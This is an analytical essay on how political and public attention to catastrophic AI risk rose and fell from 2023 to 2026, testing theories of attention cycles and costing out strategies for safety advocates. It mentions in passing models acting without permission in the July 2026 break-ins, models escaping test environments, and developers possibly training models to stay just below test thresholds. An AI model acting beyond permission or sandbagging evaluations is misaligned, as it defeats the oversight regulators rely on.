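Gallup's question is open, so respondents have to think of AI unprompted. Polls that mention AI directly found widespread worry that autumn. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 73% of respondents were concerned about a potential threat to human survival. A professor at the university said Americans were much more worried about people using AI to hurt others than about AI itself threatening humans. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) describes an Associated Press-NORC poll in which 64% held that view and about eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

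The share of workers who feared that technology could make their jobs obsolete also rose, by seven percentage points in a year to 27%, according to *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026). Some of these workers may well be counted under unemployment or the economy in the most-important-problem poll.

The forecasters who expected concern about AI to spike in 2025 were therefore wrong about the measure they had to predict, although opinion did change somewhat later than they expected. They overestimated how much attention AI would get. As in the midterm polls, many people who worried about AI still ranked other problems first.

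AI Digest's survey for 2026 included a question closer to belief. It was about net opinion in YouGov's last comparable US poll of the year, meaning the share who think AI's benefits outweigh its drawbacks minus the share who think the reverse. The starting value was −11 points. In April 2026 the matching Manifold market, *What will be the net sentiment on AI benefits vs drawbacks*, had 63 traders and was much less thinly traded than the market on public concern. Traders put 27% on the range that contained the starting value (−20 to −10), 34% on a more negative result and 40% on a less negative one (the total is 101% because of rounding). They thought opinion would probably stay negative but had no strong view on whether it would get worse.

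Public opinion did get worse on a similar question. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that the share who think AI does more harm than good rose from 31% in 2025 to 39% in 2026, while the share who think it does more good than harm fell slightly, to 9%. The resulting net figure of −30 isn't comparable with YouGov's −11, because Gallup also lets people answer that AI does equal amounts of good and harm, and 52% chose that answer. The change is therefore more useful than the level. If YouGov's figure fell by as much as Gallup's, a little over eight points, it would end at about −20, on the border between two of the market's ranges, and the traders' lack of a clear direction would look like a small mistake.

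### Predictions that Washington would wake up

None of these questions was about politicians, and Gallup's measure of public concern was a poor substitute for a measure of concern in Congress. Over three days in September 2026, dozens of members of Congress called for urgent action on AI, while about 1% of Americans named technology as the top problem, so even a perfect forecast of Gallup's poll would not have pointed to the change in Congress.

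A few people made dated predictions about elites, though in essays and stories rather than markets. In June 2024, when the summit texts had already begun to soften, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published the essay series *Situational Awareness*. He predicted that the mood in Washington would turn sombre around 2026 or 2027, as officials began to sense what was coming, and that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would have some form of its own project to build artificial general intelligence.

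The first prediction has done well. It went against the trend of the time, and two years later the Treasury secretary was warning bank chiefs about a single model. However, it is hard to score because there is no clear threshold for calling Washington's mood sombre. In September 2026, many members of Congress were frightened, but the president was dismissing the warnings. The second prediction is more specific and isn't due yet. So far the government has relied on voluntary testing, a non-binding accord and one use of export controls, none of which is a step towards building such a system itself.

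*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, describes a public backlash in October 2027 after a whistleblower's leaked memo reveals that a leading company's AI is misaligned. Congress issues subpoenas, and 20% of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem.

The trigger in *AI 2027* was well chosen. A warning from inside a company did set off the largest reaction in Congress, though it came 13 months earlier than in the story and Coxon revealed no secret memo. But the scenario's figure of 20% was far above Gallup's 1%. The comparison is a little unfair because the AI systems in the story are far more advanced by then, so a larger reaction would make sense. The scenario is also only one possible path, and it gives no probability for this part. According to Epoch AI, co-author Eli Lifland at one point had a median date of around 2031 for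 artificial general intelligence, well after the events in the story. The scenario may still have influenced other forecasters. Metaculus opened its 2028 question two months after *AI 2027* came out, and the early estimate was within one percentage point of the scenario's 20%.

Whittlestone said in November 2025 that interest might soon revive. This prediction was the most modest of the group and in some ways the most accurate. Both triggers Whittlestone mentioned occurred. Mythos, a startling new capability, came about five months later, and the break-ins that companies disclosed in July were conspicuous failures.

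| Prediction | Made | Direction | Timing | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Digest median: 2% of Americans name technology at the end of 2025 | Winter 2024–25 | Right | Fixed by the question | Three times too high |
| Aschenbrenner: Washington turns sombre around 2026 or 2027 | June 2024 | Right | Right | None given |
| Aschenbrenner: US government AGI project by 2027 or 2028 | June 2024 | Open | Open | Open |
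| *AI 2027*: backlash after an insider's leak | April 2025 | Right | About a year too late | 20% in the story, 1% so far |
| Whittlestone: interest may revive in the coming months | November 2025 | Right | Right, but loose | None given |
| Senators may introduce a bipartisan AI bill within about a week | September 2026 | Wrong | Wrong | Not applicable |

Every prediction in the table was of a rise, so the correct directions don't show whether anyone foresaw the retreat of 2024 and 2025. People also remember predictions that came true more readily than ones that didn't. The survey is valuable partly because it records the failures, including the respondents who expected a spike in public attention in 2025 that didn't happen. In the last row, Gold's report on the Senate talks described what people close to the negotiations expected, and even they were wrong about the following three weeks,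 so being close to a decision evidently doesn't make its timing easy to predict.

Before each of the three swings, no known market covered how many legislators would speak about AI catastrophe. Questions about the public opened too late for the first two swings and were open only for the third, the rise of 2026. AI Digest's survey opened two years after ChatGPT's release and about a year after France began to resist the EU's rules, and the Metaculus question on 2028 opened after the Paris summit.

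Markets on particular laws and orders can fill only part of this gap, because their prices depend heavily on the deadline. Trump postponed signing his executive order on AI from 21 May 2026 to 2 June. A market on whether he would sign by the end of May would have resolved as no, and one on whether he would sign by the end of June would have resolved as yes, even though officials were paying close attention to AI throughout. The second market also would not have shown that the text was weakened considerably before he signed it.

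## Do the swings follow a cycle?

All the dated predictions about elite attention to AI risk were that it would rise. If attention moved in a regular cycle, a forecaster could also have predicted the fall in attention in 2024 and 2025, and could now estimate when the alarm of 2026 will fade. The table compares the episodes. Its times are judgements based on dated events, because no known monthly count of talk about AI catastrophe covers the whole period.

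| Episode | Trigger | Time to peak | Time to fade | Danger discussed | Lasting effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rise of 2023 | ChatGPT's release | 6 to 11 months | About 6 months after the Bletchley summit | Misuse, bias, lost jobs and extinction | Government safety institutes, the International AI Safety Report |
| Retreat of 2024–25 | No single event | 27 months to the low point, the New Delhi text | Ended within two months | Falling behind in AI | Biden's order revoked, institutes renamed |
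| Mythos, April 2026 | A company's announcement | Same day (banks) to 5 weeks (Congress) | Under 4 weeks for the boldest proposal, otherwise unclear | Cyberattack | Voluntary testing under the June order |
| Break-ins, July 2026 | OpenAI's disclosure | 2 days to 3 weeks | Unclear, because the September alarm intervened | Models acting without permission | Members on record, no law |
| Warning of September 2026 | A researcher's resignation | 3 days | Senate talks stalled after 3 weeks, but the subject lasted until the election | Extinction | A voluntary accord, a House caucus |

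The rises seem to get faster, from months in 2023 to days in 2026. Part of this comes from the kind of evidence used, because a summit takes far longer to organise than a post on X takes to write. The rows also cover different dangers, so a theory about how attention to one problem rises and falls may not apply when a banker worries about software flaws in April and a legislator worries about extinction in September.

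### Downs's five stages

The best-known theory of a cycle comes from the economist Anthony Downs, who argued in *Up and down with ecology* (1972) that American public attention to most domestic problems passes through five stages. In the first, a bad condition alarms some experts but not the public. In the second, a dramatic event or something else causes "alarmed discovery", along with great confidence that society can solve the problem quickly. In the third, people realise that a solution would cost a lot of money and require sacrifices, partly because millions benefit from the arrangements that cause the problem. In the fourth, they become discouraged, frightened or bored, and a newer issue takes over. In the fifth, the problem gets less attention for a long period, with occasional returns of interest. Programmes that governments created during the surge usually survive, so the problem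 keeps more attention than it had before the cycle began.

The rise of 2023 and the retreat after it fit this outline fairly well. Governments were alarmed, promised institutes and summits, and then began to consider the costs. France turned against the EU's rules for general-purpose models when they seemed likely to hurt a French company. But Downs was describing ordinary people who discover what a solution would cost them, whereas here a few governments weighed the costs to their industries. The public barely entered the second stage, judging by Gallup's question, on which technology has hovered at or below 1%.

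The 2026 rise is harder to fit to Downs's cycle. Downs allowed for interest to return, but he expected less attention in the final stage than at the peak, and the 2026 rise was larger than the first. He also thought changes in public concern mostly don't reflect changes in real conditions. But AI models became far more capable between 2023 and 2026, so officials may have been reacting to a different problem rather than rediscovering the old one.

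Downs didn't expect every problem to go through the cycle. Those that do generally have three features: most people aren't suffering from the problem, its causes benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and it isn't exciting, or no longer is. Catastrophic AI risk has the first two, since the catastrophe hasn't happened and many people profit from AI. It has the third only in quiet periods. Companies keep producing startling new material, which may be why attention returned so strongly.

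Downs relied on his impressions, so the political scientists Peters and Hogwood looked for the cycle in data. For *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985), they coded 2,071 occasions between 1933 and 1982 when the US government created, replaced or abolished an agency or other body, and treated each as a sign of political attention. Almost every policy area had a clear peak decade. In the five areas where they highlighted a difference before and after the peak, activity averaged 66% higher after the peak than before it, which is consistent with Downs's claim about lasting effects.

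The pattern has exceptions, so a surge doesn't guarantee a permanently busier government. Based on the paper's counts, transport had about 2.2 changes a year before its peak decade, the 1960s, and 1.8 a year after it. Housing also fell, from about 2.4 a year in the 1930s to 1.5 a year after its peak in the 1940s.

Peters and Hogwood also noticed that Downs didn't make clear whether people realise the cost before or after the government acts. The order matters a lot for AI. Britain set up its institute while attention was high, and it survived the later drop in attention under a new name, which is close to what Peters and Hogwood call succession. The US Senate held closed forums in the autumn of 2023 but had passed nothing by the time interest faded.

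People can keep caring about an issue after attention to it declines. Resources for the Future's *environment an enduring concern* reviewed polls from the decade after the first environmental surge and found that pollution had largely disappeared from Americans' lists of the biggest problems, while support for protecting the environment held up. The World Economic Forum's respondents were similarly steady about AI during the retreat.

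### Long calm, sudden bursts

In Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones's theory of punctuated equilibrium, policy on a subject changes slowly for years and then a great deal at once, with no regular cycle. *Essays on Policy Dynamics* (Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues, 2006) starts from the fact that governments, like people, have limited attention. Small communities of specialists handle thousands of issues at the same time, out of the public eye, but Congress and the president can deal with only a few.

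In this theory, such a community is called a policy monopoly when one interest dominates it. Its members share a simple, attractive image of the subject, such as nuclear power as economic progress, and this image keeps outsiders away. Pressure for change usually dies out (negative feedback). If a different image takes hold, such as nuclear power as a danger, new politicians and institutions get involved and each arrival attracts more (positive feedback), so a small event can have a large effect.

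Their example is crime in the United States, where press coverage, public concern and congressional hearings all rose together in the late 1960s. Congress passed a major crime law in 1968, and federal spending on crime and justice doubled in real terms between 1969 and 1972. The three measures later stopped moving together, but the new programmes had already changed policy.

There was positive feedback in September 2026, as Coxon's colleagues and then members of Congress reacted to his resignation and to each other. But unlike in the crime example, the public did not start naming technology as the country's top problem, and no major law or budget followed. Baumgartner and colleagues say that a place on the main agenda is necessary for a large policy change but doesn't guarantee one.

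A second essay in the same collection helps explain the gap between talk and law. It proposes that public priorities carry over into government action best where institutions put up little resistance. The same reasoning applies to alarm among legislators, because a member can give a speech alone, but a law needs both chambers and usually the president. The burst of speeches in September led to no statute, as this reasoning would have suggested.

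It is hard to say what would count against this theory. Cairney (2011), in *Punctuated Equilibrium*, warns against equating a punctuation with a single event, because an event can start a long explosive process and stability may not return for a very long time. If so, everything since ChatGPT could be one continuing punctuation, and the retreat of 2024 and 2025 a lull within it. Baumgartner and colleagues test the theory by comparing many yearly changes in national budgets over decades, but nobody can yet make a similar comparison for AI risk.

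### Windows and focusing events

The political scientist John Kingdon was more interested in why a particular proposal gets its chance. The textbook chapter *Policy Streams and "Windows" of Opportunity* describes his three streams: problems that people notice, policies that specialists have worked out, and politics, which includes the public mood and who holds power. When the three come together, a policy window opens briefly, and a proposal that was impossible a month earlier can pass.

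Mythos is the clearest example of a policy window among the AI episodes. The problem emerged in April 2026, when parts of a testing framework were already in draft, and the banks' alarm made the subject hard for the White House to ignore. Together, these led to the June order. In September the problem was more prominent and several proposals existed, but the president and the Republican leaders of Congress were unwilling to back a strong law, so there was no window for one. A window can also open for repeal. Trump's return to office in 2025 gave opponents of Biden's order the chance to remove it on the first day.

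This account explains action better than attention. It is also prone to hindsight bias, because people tend to conclude that a window was open when something passed and closed when nothing did. For a fair test, someone would have to rate the three streams before the outcome was known. According to Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026), Kingdon's framework also has trouble explaining why so many subjects stay unchanged for years when so much could disturb them. Policy monopolies are one explanation.

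Kingdon thought problems often need a push from a focusing event, a term he used broadly to include crises, symbols that catch on and politicians' personal experiences. Birkland (2018) argues that this definition is too broad, and that other researchers have mostly taken up only the idea of a sudden, unpredictable event that pushes everything else off the agenda. In his earlier work, Birkland required a focusing event to be sudden, rare, and either harmful or a sign of greater harm to come. Officials and the public also had to learn of it at about the same time.

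All three triggers of 2026 fit Kingdon's definition, but only the July break-ins fit Birkland's well. Mythos had harmed nobody, and Anthropic had told officials about it in advance. Coxon's resignation was sudden but was only a warning, though a generous reader could call it a sign of future harm. Kingdon's broader definition can describe any of these cases after the event, so it is of little use for predicting the next one. Birkland's narrower definition doesn't help predict when an event will occur either. It only gives forecasters a reason to expect a faster reaction to a break-in than to a report.

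### A rising trend with noise

In the simplest account, attention to AI's risks rises as AI spreads through the economy, and random events push it above or below the trend, with no stages or windows. If this is right, each dip should end higher than the last, and the time between peaks should follow no pattern.

Broad measures fit this pattern well. The share of British company reports that mention any risk from AI rose every year from 2022 to 2025, and mentions of AI in legislatures rose through 2024. Older news coverage also fits. Ryazanov and colleagues review studies that found steep growth from about 2014 to 2016. In one of them, about 40% of mentions of AI between 1991 and 2018 came from 2018. Another, by Nguyen and Hekman, found that coverage in leading English-language outlets declined after 2018, and suggested that 2018 was the peak of a hype cycle. ChatGPT later sent coverage far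 higher.

Noise is a less plausible explanation for the decline in attention to catastrophic risk. The summit texts went from mentioning "catastrophic" harm in 2023 to not mentioning severe risk at all in early 2026. For noise to explain this, attention would have to stay below its trend for a very long time. If noise were independent from one quarter to the next, and attention were equally likely to be above or below its trend, the chance of at least eight quarters in a row below the trend, somewhere in the 16 quarters from 2023 to 2026, would be 10/512, or about 2%. Long runs are more likely than this suggests because noise in politics is seldom independent, as a government that drops a subject tends not to return to it. But when a decline lasts two years and has known causes, such as an election, calling it noise explains very little.

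### Why the effect of model releases is hard to test

It is hard to test whether attention follows the release of new AI models, as many people assume, because companies now release models so often that one comes shortly before almost any change in attention. Anthropic and OpenAI alone announced or released at least five notable models between early April and the end of June 2026: Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5, Fable 5, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6. If each counts as a possible cause of changes over the following two weeks, the five could cover up to ten of those twelve weeks. ChatGPT and Mythos do seem to support the assumption, and Bruinsma and colleagues cite a study by Xian and colleagues in which spikes in news about generative AI matched major breakthroughs and policy debates.

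An invented example shows what a proper comparison requires. Of 100 weeks, 80 fall within two weeks of a release, and attention spikes in ten of the 100.

| | Weeks | Spikes | Spikes per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soon after a release | 80 | 8 | 10% |
| Ordinary weeks | 20 | 2 | 10% |

Spikes were no more common after a release than in other weeks. Eight of the ten spikes followed a release, but so did eight in ten of all weeks. Even if all ten spikes had followed a release, the evidence would be weak. There were so few other weeks for a spike to fall in that this would happen by luck about 10% of the time.

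An analyst could try to get around this by counting only important releases. Suppose 20 weeks follow an important release and contain six of the ten spikes. The spike rate is then 30% in those weeks and 5% in the other 80. Whether that difference means anything depends on how the analyst chose the releases, because people remember a release as important partly because it drew a reaction. A list made from memory would probably include Mythos and omit GPT-5.5, which was similarly capable. The analyst needs a rule that doesn't depend on the reaction, such as including every model that sets a record on a chosen test.

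What counts as a release is also unclear. Anthropic held Mythos back from the public, and that decision was part of what alarmed people. The two later triggers of 2026 were a disclosure and a resignation.

### Event studies, and which group moves first

Economists measure the effect of an event with a standard method called an event study. The researcher uses earlier weeks to estimate how much attention to expect, subtracts this from the attention observed in each week after the event, and adds up the differences. Suppose 20 members of Congress would normally speak about AI risk in a week, and 45, 30 and 22 do so in the three weeks after some incident. The excess is 25 + 10 + 2 = 37. The researcher then repeats the calculation for many randomly chosen dates. If only one in a hundred of those dates has an excess of at least 37, the incident probably increased attention.

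The method needs a quiet period before each event, and 2026 had none. The August letters about the July break-ins came in the weeks before Coxon's resignation, so the expected level for September would already be high. OpenAI published its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem on the same day as Coxon's post, and no calculation based on dates can separate their effects. The launch of ChatGPT is a cleaner case, but it is only one event, and Ryazanov and colleagues say they do not establish formal causality between the launch and the changes in language.

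Another kind of test asks whether one group's attention helps predict another's. Let C be the number of posts about AI by members of Congress in a week, and P the number by the public. The researcher fits an equation such as

C(t) = a + b₁C(t−1) + b₂C(t−2) + c₁P(t−1) + c₂P(t−2) + error.

The terms with b account for Congress's own posting habits. If the terms with c still improve the prediction, the public's posts lead those of Congress by a week or two. This lead would not prove that the public influences Congress, since the same news could reach enthusiasts one week and legislators the next.

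Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, did this for 2017 to 2019. The study used 4.9 million public posts on Twitter with the hashtag #AI, 1,477 posts about AI by members of Congress and 5,773 *New York Times* articles. Schiff used keyword lists to identify three ways of framing AI: innovation, ethics and competition with other countries. A post could belong to more than one.

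The first analysis compared the groups within the same week. The table gives the change in congressional posts when the public's posts were one standard deviation (roughly the size of a typical fluctuation) above normal. The p-value is the chance of a result at least this strong if there were no real relationship.

| Subject | Extra congressional posts per week | Increase over the baseline | p-value |
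|---|---|---|---|
| AI in general | 1.49 | 22.4% | 0.003 |
| Innovation | 0.46 | 20.2% | 0.015 |
| Ethics | 0.26 | 13.1% | 0.149 |
| Competition | 0.03 | 3.7% | 0.733 |

In the other direction, a similar rise in congressional posts went with only 2.4% more public posts. Schiff takes this imbalance as a sign that the influence runs mostly from the public to Congress. I wouldn't rely heavily on the imbalance, because the p-values in the two directions are almost the same (0.003 and 0.002), as one would expect from a single association measured from both ends. The percentages differ largely because Congress posted so little that one or two extra posts make a big percentage change. The baseline is also puzzling. Schiff gives 6.66 congressional posts a week, but 1,477 posts over three years is about 9.5 a week, and against that figure the increase in congressional posts would be about 16%.

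The second analysis used the two earlier weeks, as in the equation, and is better evidence about whose attention moves first. Public posts explained about 9 to 10% of the variation in congressional attention to AI, while Congress had no such influence on the public. The *New York Times* had a borderline effect on Congress. The public's influence is somewhat surprising, because Barberá and colleagues found in an earlier study of 100 policy topics that the general public did not lead Congress. But people who use the hashtag #AI are not typical of the general public. Many probably work with AI or follow it closely, which would make them more like experts than like Gallup's respondents.

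The results on ethics are the most relevant to AI risk. The share of congressional AI posts about ethics grew from almost nothing to about half in three years. Among the public, the share rose only from 5 or 6% to 8%, and the public's posts on ethics did not reliably predict those of Congress. Legislators apparently took up the subject for their own reasons or were influenced by people the study didn't measure. Gallup's poll also showed no public alarm to match the alarm in Congress in September 2026.

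Schiff had no category for catastrophic risk, and acknowledges that the models leave out elections and focusing events and that the congressional data are sparse. The study period also ends three years before ChatGPT's release. Congress has said far more about AI since then, so repeating the study with data from 2023 to 2026 would be much more informative, particularly if it treated posts by AI company staff as a separate group.

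### Elections, governments, campaigns and China

Elections are an obvious alternative to model releases as an explanation for swings in attention. They help explain why Democrats led the calls for action in September 2026. Research has found that members of Congress speak more when their party is in the minority, so the same people might have said less if their party had been in power. But attention rose in 2023, a year without a federal election, and attention to catastrophic risk was falling during the 2024 presidential campaign. Elections seem to increase attention to subjects that are already prominent, and can just as easily draw attention away from less prominent ones.

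Changes of government explain much of what happened in early 2025, but they can't explain the American part of the rise in 2026, because the same administration was in office during the 2025 retreat. Comparing the two years is about as close as this history comes to an experiment that changes the circumstances and keeps the government the same.

Organised campaigns are steadier than elite attention. ControlAI's even growth in Britain suggests that a campaign can gain committed politicians whatever the political conditions, and that campaigning alone doesn't cause the spikes in attention. Campaigns do seem to influence the words people use during a spike, as when von der Leyen borrowed from the extinction statement.

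Competition with China is the hardest driver to assess because it was present in every episode, so it cannot by itself explain why attention rose in one and fell in another. Schiff found that the topic's share of congressional AI posts grew from about zero to a quarter between 2017 and 2019. Competition with China better explains how politicians responded to AI risk. When Trump invoked China in May and September 2026, AI risk stayed prominent while the proposed response shrank.

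### Climate change in Congress, 1996 to 2015

Climate change offers a much longer record of legislators talking about a large and disputed danger. *'Time to Wake Up'* (Guber, Bohr and Dunlap, 2020) searched twenty years of floor debate in the *Congressional Record* for "climate change", "global warming" or "greenhouse gas" and found 5,707 speeches. Many mentioned the subject only in passing, so the researchers kept the 2,727 that used the terms at least twice, which excluded over half. Counts of speeches about AI could likewise overstate attention if they include passing mentions.

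Speeches about climate change peaked in both chambers of Congress between 2007 and 2009. The film *An Inconvenient Truth* and a Nobel Peace Prize for Al Gore and the UN's climate panel had made the subject prominent. The highest point in the series was a single week in June 2008, when the Senate debated a bill to cap emissions and let companies trade permits. Month-to-month changes mostly followed the business of Congress, especially debates on bills and amendments.

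Legislators therefore gave the speeches partly because they had scheduled a debate. If Congress holds a floor debate on an AI safety bill, speeches about AI risk will jump that week whether or not anyone has become more worried.

Attention fell when the legislation failed. Petrol cost nearly $4 a gallon in 2008, and Democrats did not want to add to voters' energy bills. Many stayed silent and left the debate to Republican opponents. A similar bill passed the House in 2009, but the Senate never held a final vote. A scandal over leaked emails between climate scientists had also given opponents new material. Newspaper coverage and public concern fell as well, and Guber and colleagues think political leaders' silence contributed.

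Legislators backed away once the cost to voters became clear, which fits Downs's third stage better than anything in the AI record does. Supporters of the 2008 bill also wrongly believed that a window for legislation had opened. AI safety legislation has not yet had a comparable test, because no bill has come close enough to passing for voters to feel its cost.

In April 2012, Sheldon Whitehouse, a Democrat from Rhode Island, began giving a climate speech every week the Senate was in session. From then until 2015 he gave 32% of all Democratic climate speeches in the Senate, so a count of speeches in those years partly measures his persistence. The speeches kept climate on the record but, by his own assessment, did little to change the debate.

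Over the same two decades, the parties diverged in how they discussed the subject. Democrats talked increasingly about extreme weather, health and green jobs, while Republicans talked about fossil fuels and the details of the bills they opposed. Members of both parties still use some of the same language about AI risk, but their general attitudes to AI had already diverged by mid-2026.

### Too few peaks for a period

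Each theory fits some episode, but this is weak evidence for any of them, because the theories are flexible, there are only five episodes, and a match is easy to find afterwards. Downs's cycle fits the rise of 2023 and the start of the retreat, if governments are substituted for the public. Kingdon's windows fit the revocation of Biden's order and the response to Mythos, and Birkland's focusing event fits the July break-ins. The feedback that Baumgartner and Jones describe fits the three days after Coxon's post, but not the lack of legislation afterwards. A rising trend fits the broad counts of AI mentions.

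There is almost no evidence that the swings recur at a regular interval. The Bletchley summit in November 2023 and the alarm of September 2026 were 34 months apart, but one interval cannot show whether the next will be similar. If Mythos and the July break-ins count as separate peaks, there are three intervals of about 29, 3.5 and 1.6 months. Their average is 11 months, so the estimated period changes threefold depending on which events count as peaks.

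Peaks that arrive at random would also have gaps between them. If peaks arrive independently at a constant average rate, a single gap of 34 months is compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with an average gap of anywhere from nine months to more than a century. The climate record doesn't help, since twenty years of speeches contain only one broad peak. If peaks in attention to AI risk did come every 34 months, we wouldn't have observed five intervals until early 2038.

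## How safety strategy can hedge against the swings

Nobody can reliably predict when attention to AI risk will next rise or fall, so people who work on AI safety need plans that hold up either way. Whittlestone says they can try to raise political interest, accept its current level and look for policies that also serve other goals, or prepare proposals for when interest returns. Whittlestone would like several organisations to cover all three approaches at once between them, because few could do so alone.

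### Where each approach works and fails

Safety advocates' clearest success in raising a politician's interest was probably with Rishi Sunak. In *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This*, Anton Leicht, a Carnegie fellow who writes on AI politics, attributes Britain's AI Safety Institute and the Bletchley summit to Sunak's repeated meetings with prominent advocates. Leicht argued in 2025 that this would be hard to repeat. In his account, politicians in 2023 knew they didn't understand AI and welcomed experts who could explain it. By 2025 many thought they understood it, and their aides could look up which side an expert had taken in the fight over California's safety bill.

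ControlAI's British campaign won most of its supporters after 2023, so Leicht may be too pessimistic about one-to-one persuasion. But Whittlestone notes that the approach assumes people would care more if they knew more, and some officials have heard the case and rejected it. Officials who are persuaded can also leave office, as Sunak did in 2024.

Whittlestone suggests safety policies that also serve other goals, such as using AI to develop vaccines, which would please a government that wants growth and would also help against engineered pathogens. Another suggestion is crisis planning, since any government would want to be ready for a wave of AI-assisted attacks on its infrastructure. Britain's institute is the best existing example of a policy that serves several goals. Ministers who wanted investment and security had their own reasons to keep it, and it continued to study loss of control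 after they took "safety" out of its name.

But the goals overlap only in part, and what falls outside the overlap may be most important. Trump's June 2026 order served national security, and it covered hacking but not loss of control. Whittlestone also warns against passing off safety policies as something else, which is dishonest. Leicht doubts it would work, because officials will notice when the new head of "AI security" presents last year's safety proposals. A new name helps only if the agenda changes too, and Leicht saw little discussion of which 2023 demands advocates would give up.

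California shows how preparation can help. In 2024 the governor vetoed a demanding AI safety bill by state senator Scott Wiener. A year later, while interest in AI risk was still falling in Washington, Wiener got a narrower bill enacted. It requires the leading developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. Work on the first bill had in effect prepared for the second. But preparation costs money now, and the chance to use it may never come.

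### When preparing a bill pays

Suppose it costs 1 unit of money and effort to prepare a bill. If a window opens, the bill has a 25% chance of passing, and it would be worth 20 units more than a hasty one with the same chance. (All these numbers are invented.) If p is the chance that a window opens, preparation gains 0.25 × 20 × p = 5p on average. It pays if 5p is more than 1, so p has to exceed 20%. In general,

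threshold = cost ÷ (chance of passing × extra value).

Now suppose the window lasts three weeks and drafting takes six months. Anyone who starts drafting when the window opens won't finish before it closes, so the alternative to a prepared bill is no law rather than a hasty one. If the hasty law would have been worth 10 units, the prepared one is worth 30, and the threshold drops to 13%.

Short windows also hurt people who start early. If the window is equally likely to open at any time in the next two years, there is a one-in-four chance that it opens before the draft is ready. Legislatures also need time, so a three-week window might cut a bill's chance of passing from 25% to 5%. The table adds these effects one at a time, then returns to the original case to show the effect of bills going out of date.

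| Case | Average gain if a window opens | Cost | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original case | 0.25 × 20 = 5 | 1 | 20% |
| Window too short to draft a hasty bill | 0.25 × 30 = 7.5 | 1 | 13% |
| Also, a quarter of windows open too early | 7.5 × 0.75 ≈ 5.6 | 1 | 18% |
| Also, the chance of passing falls to 5% | 0.05 × 30 × 0.75 ≈ 1.1 | 1 | 89% |
| Original case, but a 50% chance the bill is out of date | 2.5 | 1 | 40% |
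| Original case, with two years of updates at 0.25 a year | 5 | 1.5 | 30% |

Preparing a bill in advance therefore saves drafting time, but Congress also legislates slowly, which is a strong reason not to bother unless the preparation goes beyond the text. A bill is much more likely to pass within three weeks if it already has sponsors, has had a hearing and has a place in a larger bill that Congress must pass than if it is only a good draft. Executive orders are faster, as the response to Mythos showed.

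Going out of date is a serious problem for AI bills. A bill written in 2024 might well have contained nothing useful about models that escape their test environments. In the example, updating the bill regularly is better than accepting a 50% chance that it is useless.

The hardest number to estimate is p. Congress passed no AI safety law in the four years after ChatGPT's release, but this is weak evidence that windows are rare. Even if a window had opened every year and each had given a prepared bill a 25% chance of passing, there would still have been about a 32% chance of no law (0.75⁴).

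### Laws that outlast the mood

Executive orders can be signed quickly but also revoked quickly, and Biden's order on AI lasted less than 15 months. Opponents usually need both chambers of Congress and the president to end a programme that is written into law. In June 2026 Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan published a draft that would write some existing AI programmes into law and, in exchange, preempt state laws for three years, according to Kelley (2026), in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*. A safety group objected that the draft did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI", as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported.

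Suspending state laws would be a major concession for anyone trying to hedge, because those laws are themselves a hedge against indifference in Washington. New York followed California with a law on frontier models in December 2025, and Illinois added yearly independent audits in July 2026. If Congress suspended such laws and then lost interest, neither level of government would be doing much. The three-year limit would reduce the damage, because the states would get their powers back without another vote.

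The most durable laws can also expand after they pass. Britain's Online Safety Act lets the regulator extend its codes of practice without a new act of Parliament. More than half a million people signed a petition to repeal the act, but Parliament debated and rejected the idea. However, child safety has a large and constant public following in both main parties, which catastrophic AI risk lacks.

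### Rules that wait for a test result

While legislators are interested in AI risk, they could also pass duties that take effect later, when a model reaches a set score on an official test. Such a rule should meet less resistance because it costs companies nothing at first, and it would take effect even if legislators had lost interest by then. The ministers at Seoul had a similar idea when they promised thresholds for severe risk.

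Rules triggered by test results would partly correct for uneven political attention. Politicians reacted strongly to Mythos and weakly to GPT-5.5, but a rule for any model that completes the British institute's simulated attack at least once in ten attempts would have covered both.

A threshold of three successes in ten attempts would have covered only Mythos, and luck would have decided much of the outcome. A model with a true success rate of 25% would reach that threshold in about 47% of such tests. Regulators would need many more attempts, or several different tests. Companies might also train a model to stay just below the threshold, and a test that measures hacking well may completely miss the next danger. OpenAI and Anthropic couldn't agree on a measure in late 2026, even though both wanted some kind of limit. A sensible law would name the agency that picks the tests and let it replace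 them.

### Friends in both parties, and money in the bank

The prospects of a proposal sponsored by only one party depend on the next election. Voters don't seem to require politicians to divide by party on AI. *What's scaring people about AI?*, by Travis M., found no statistically significant effect of political alignment on people's overall concern about AI. Politicians do react to each other, though. Schneier on Security's *AI in the 2026 Midterm Elections* (2025) describes how congressional Democrats responded to the Trump administration's use of AI in government by demanding that it stop, while still supporting lawful uses of the technology. Their position was reasonable, but it was largely determined by the other party's actions.

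Encode, an advocacy group that helped pass California's 2025 law, recruits allies who disagree on many other issues, including family-first conservatives, bereaved mothers, Hollywood actors and safety researchers. Its founder, Sneha Revanur, told Zershaaneh Qureshi that in uncertain situations, "If you do everything, you will win." A group that tries many things loses less from one bad guess about the political mood, but it needs enough money to pay for the attempts that fail, and most groups don't have that much.

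In Washington, support from both parties is close to a legal necessity. Londono (2026) points out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that members of the new Congress want to regulate AI, but a bill has to survive a presidential veto. Londono, who writes for the libertarian Cato Institute, sees the veto as a chance for light rules. Without President Trump's signature, supporters would need two-thirds of both chambers, including 67 senators if all vote. Amram counted 42 senators who took catastrophic risk seriously, and some of them would surely oppose any particular bill.

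Safety groups can also hedge by keeping reserves of money and staff, though this gets less discussion. Donations probably follow the news. Suppose a group receives 3 units of funding in a year of alarm and half a unit in each of the two quiet years after it. If it hires for a budget of 3 units, it will have to dismiss most of its staff a year later and will lose their contacts in Congress. If it spends 1.33 units a year instead, it can keep everyone it hires. But it will do less in the year when politicians are listening, and anyone who expects a catastrophe within a few years will find saving hard to justify.

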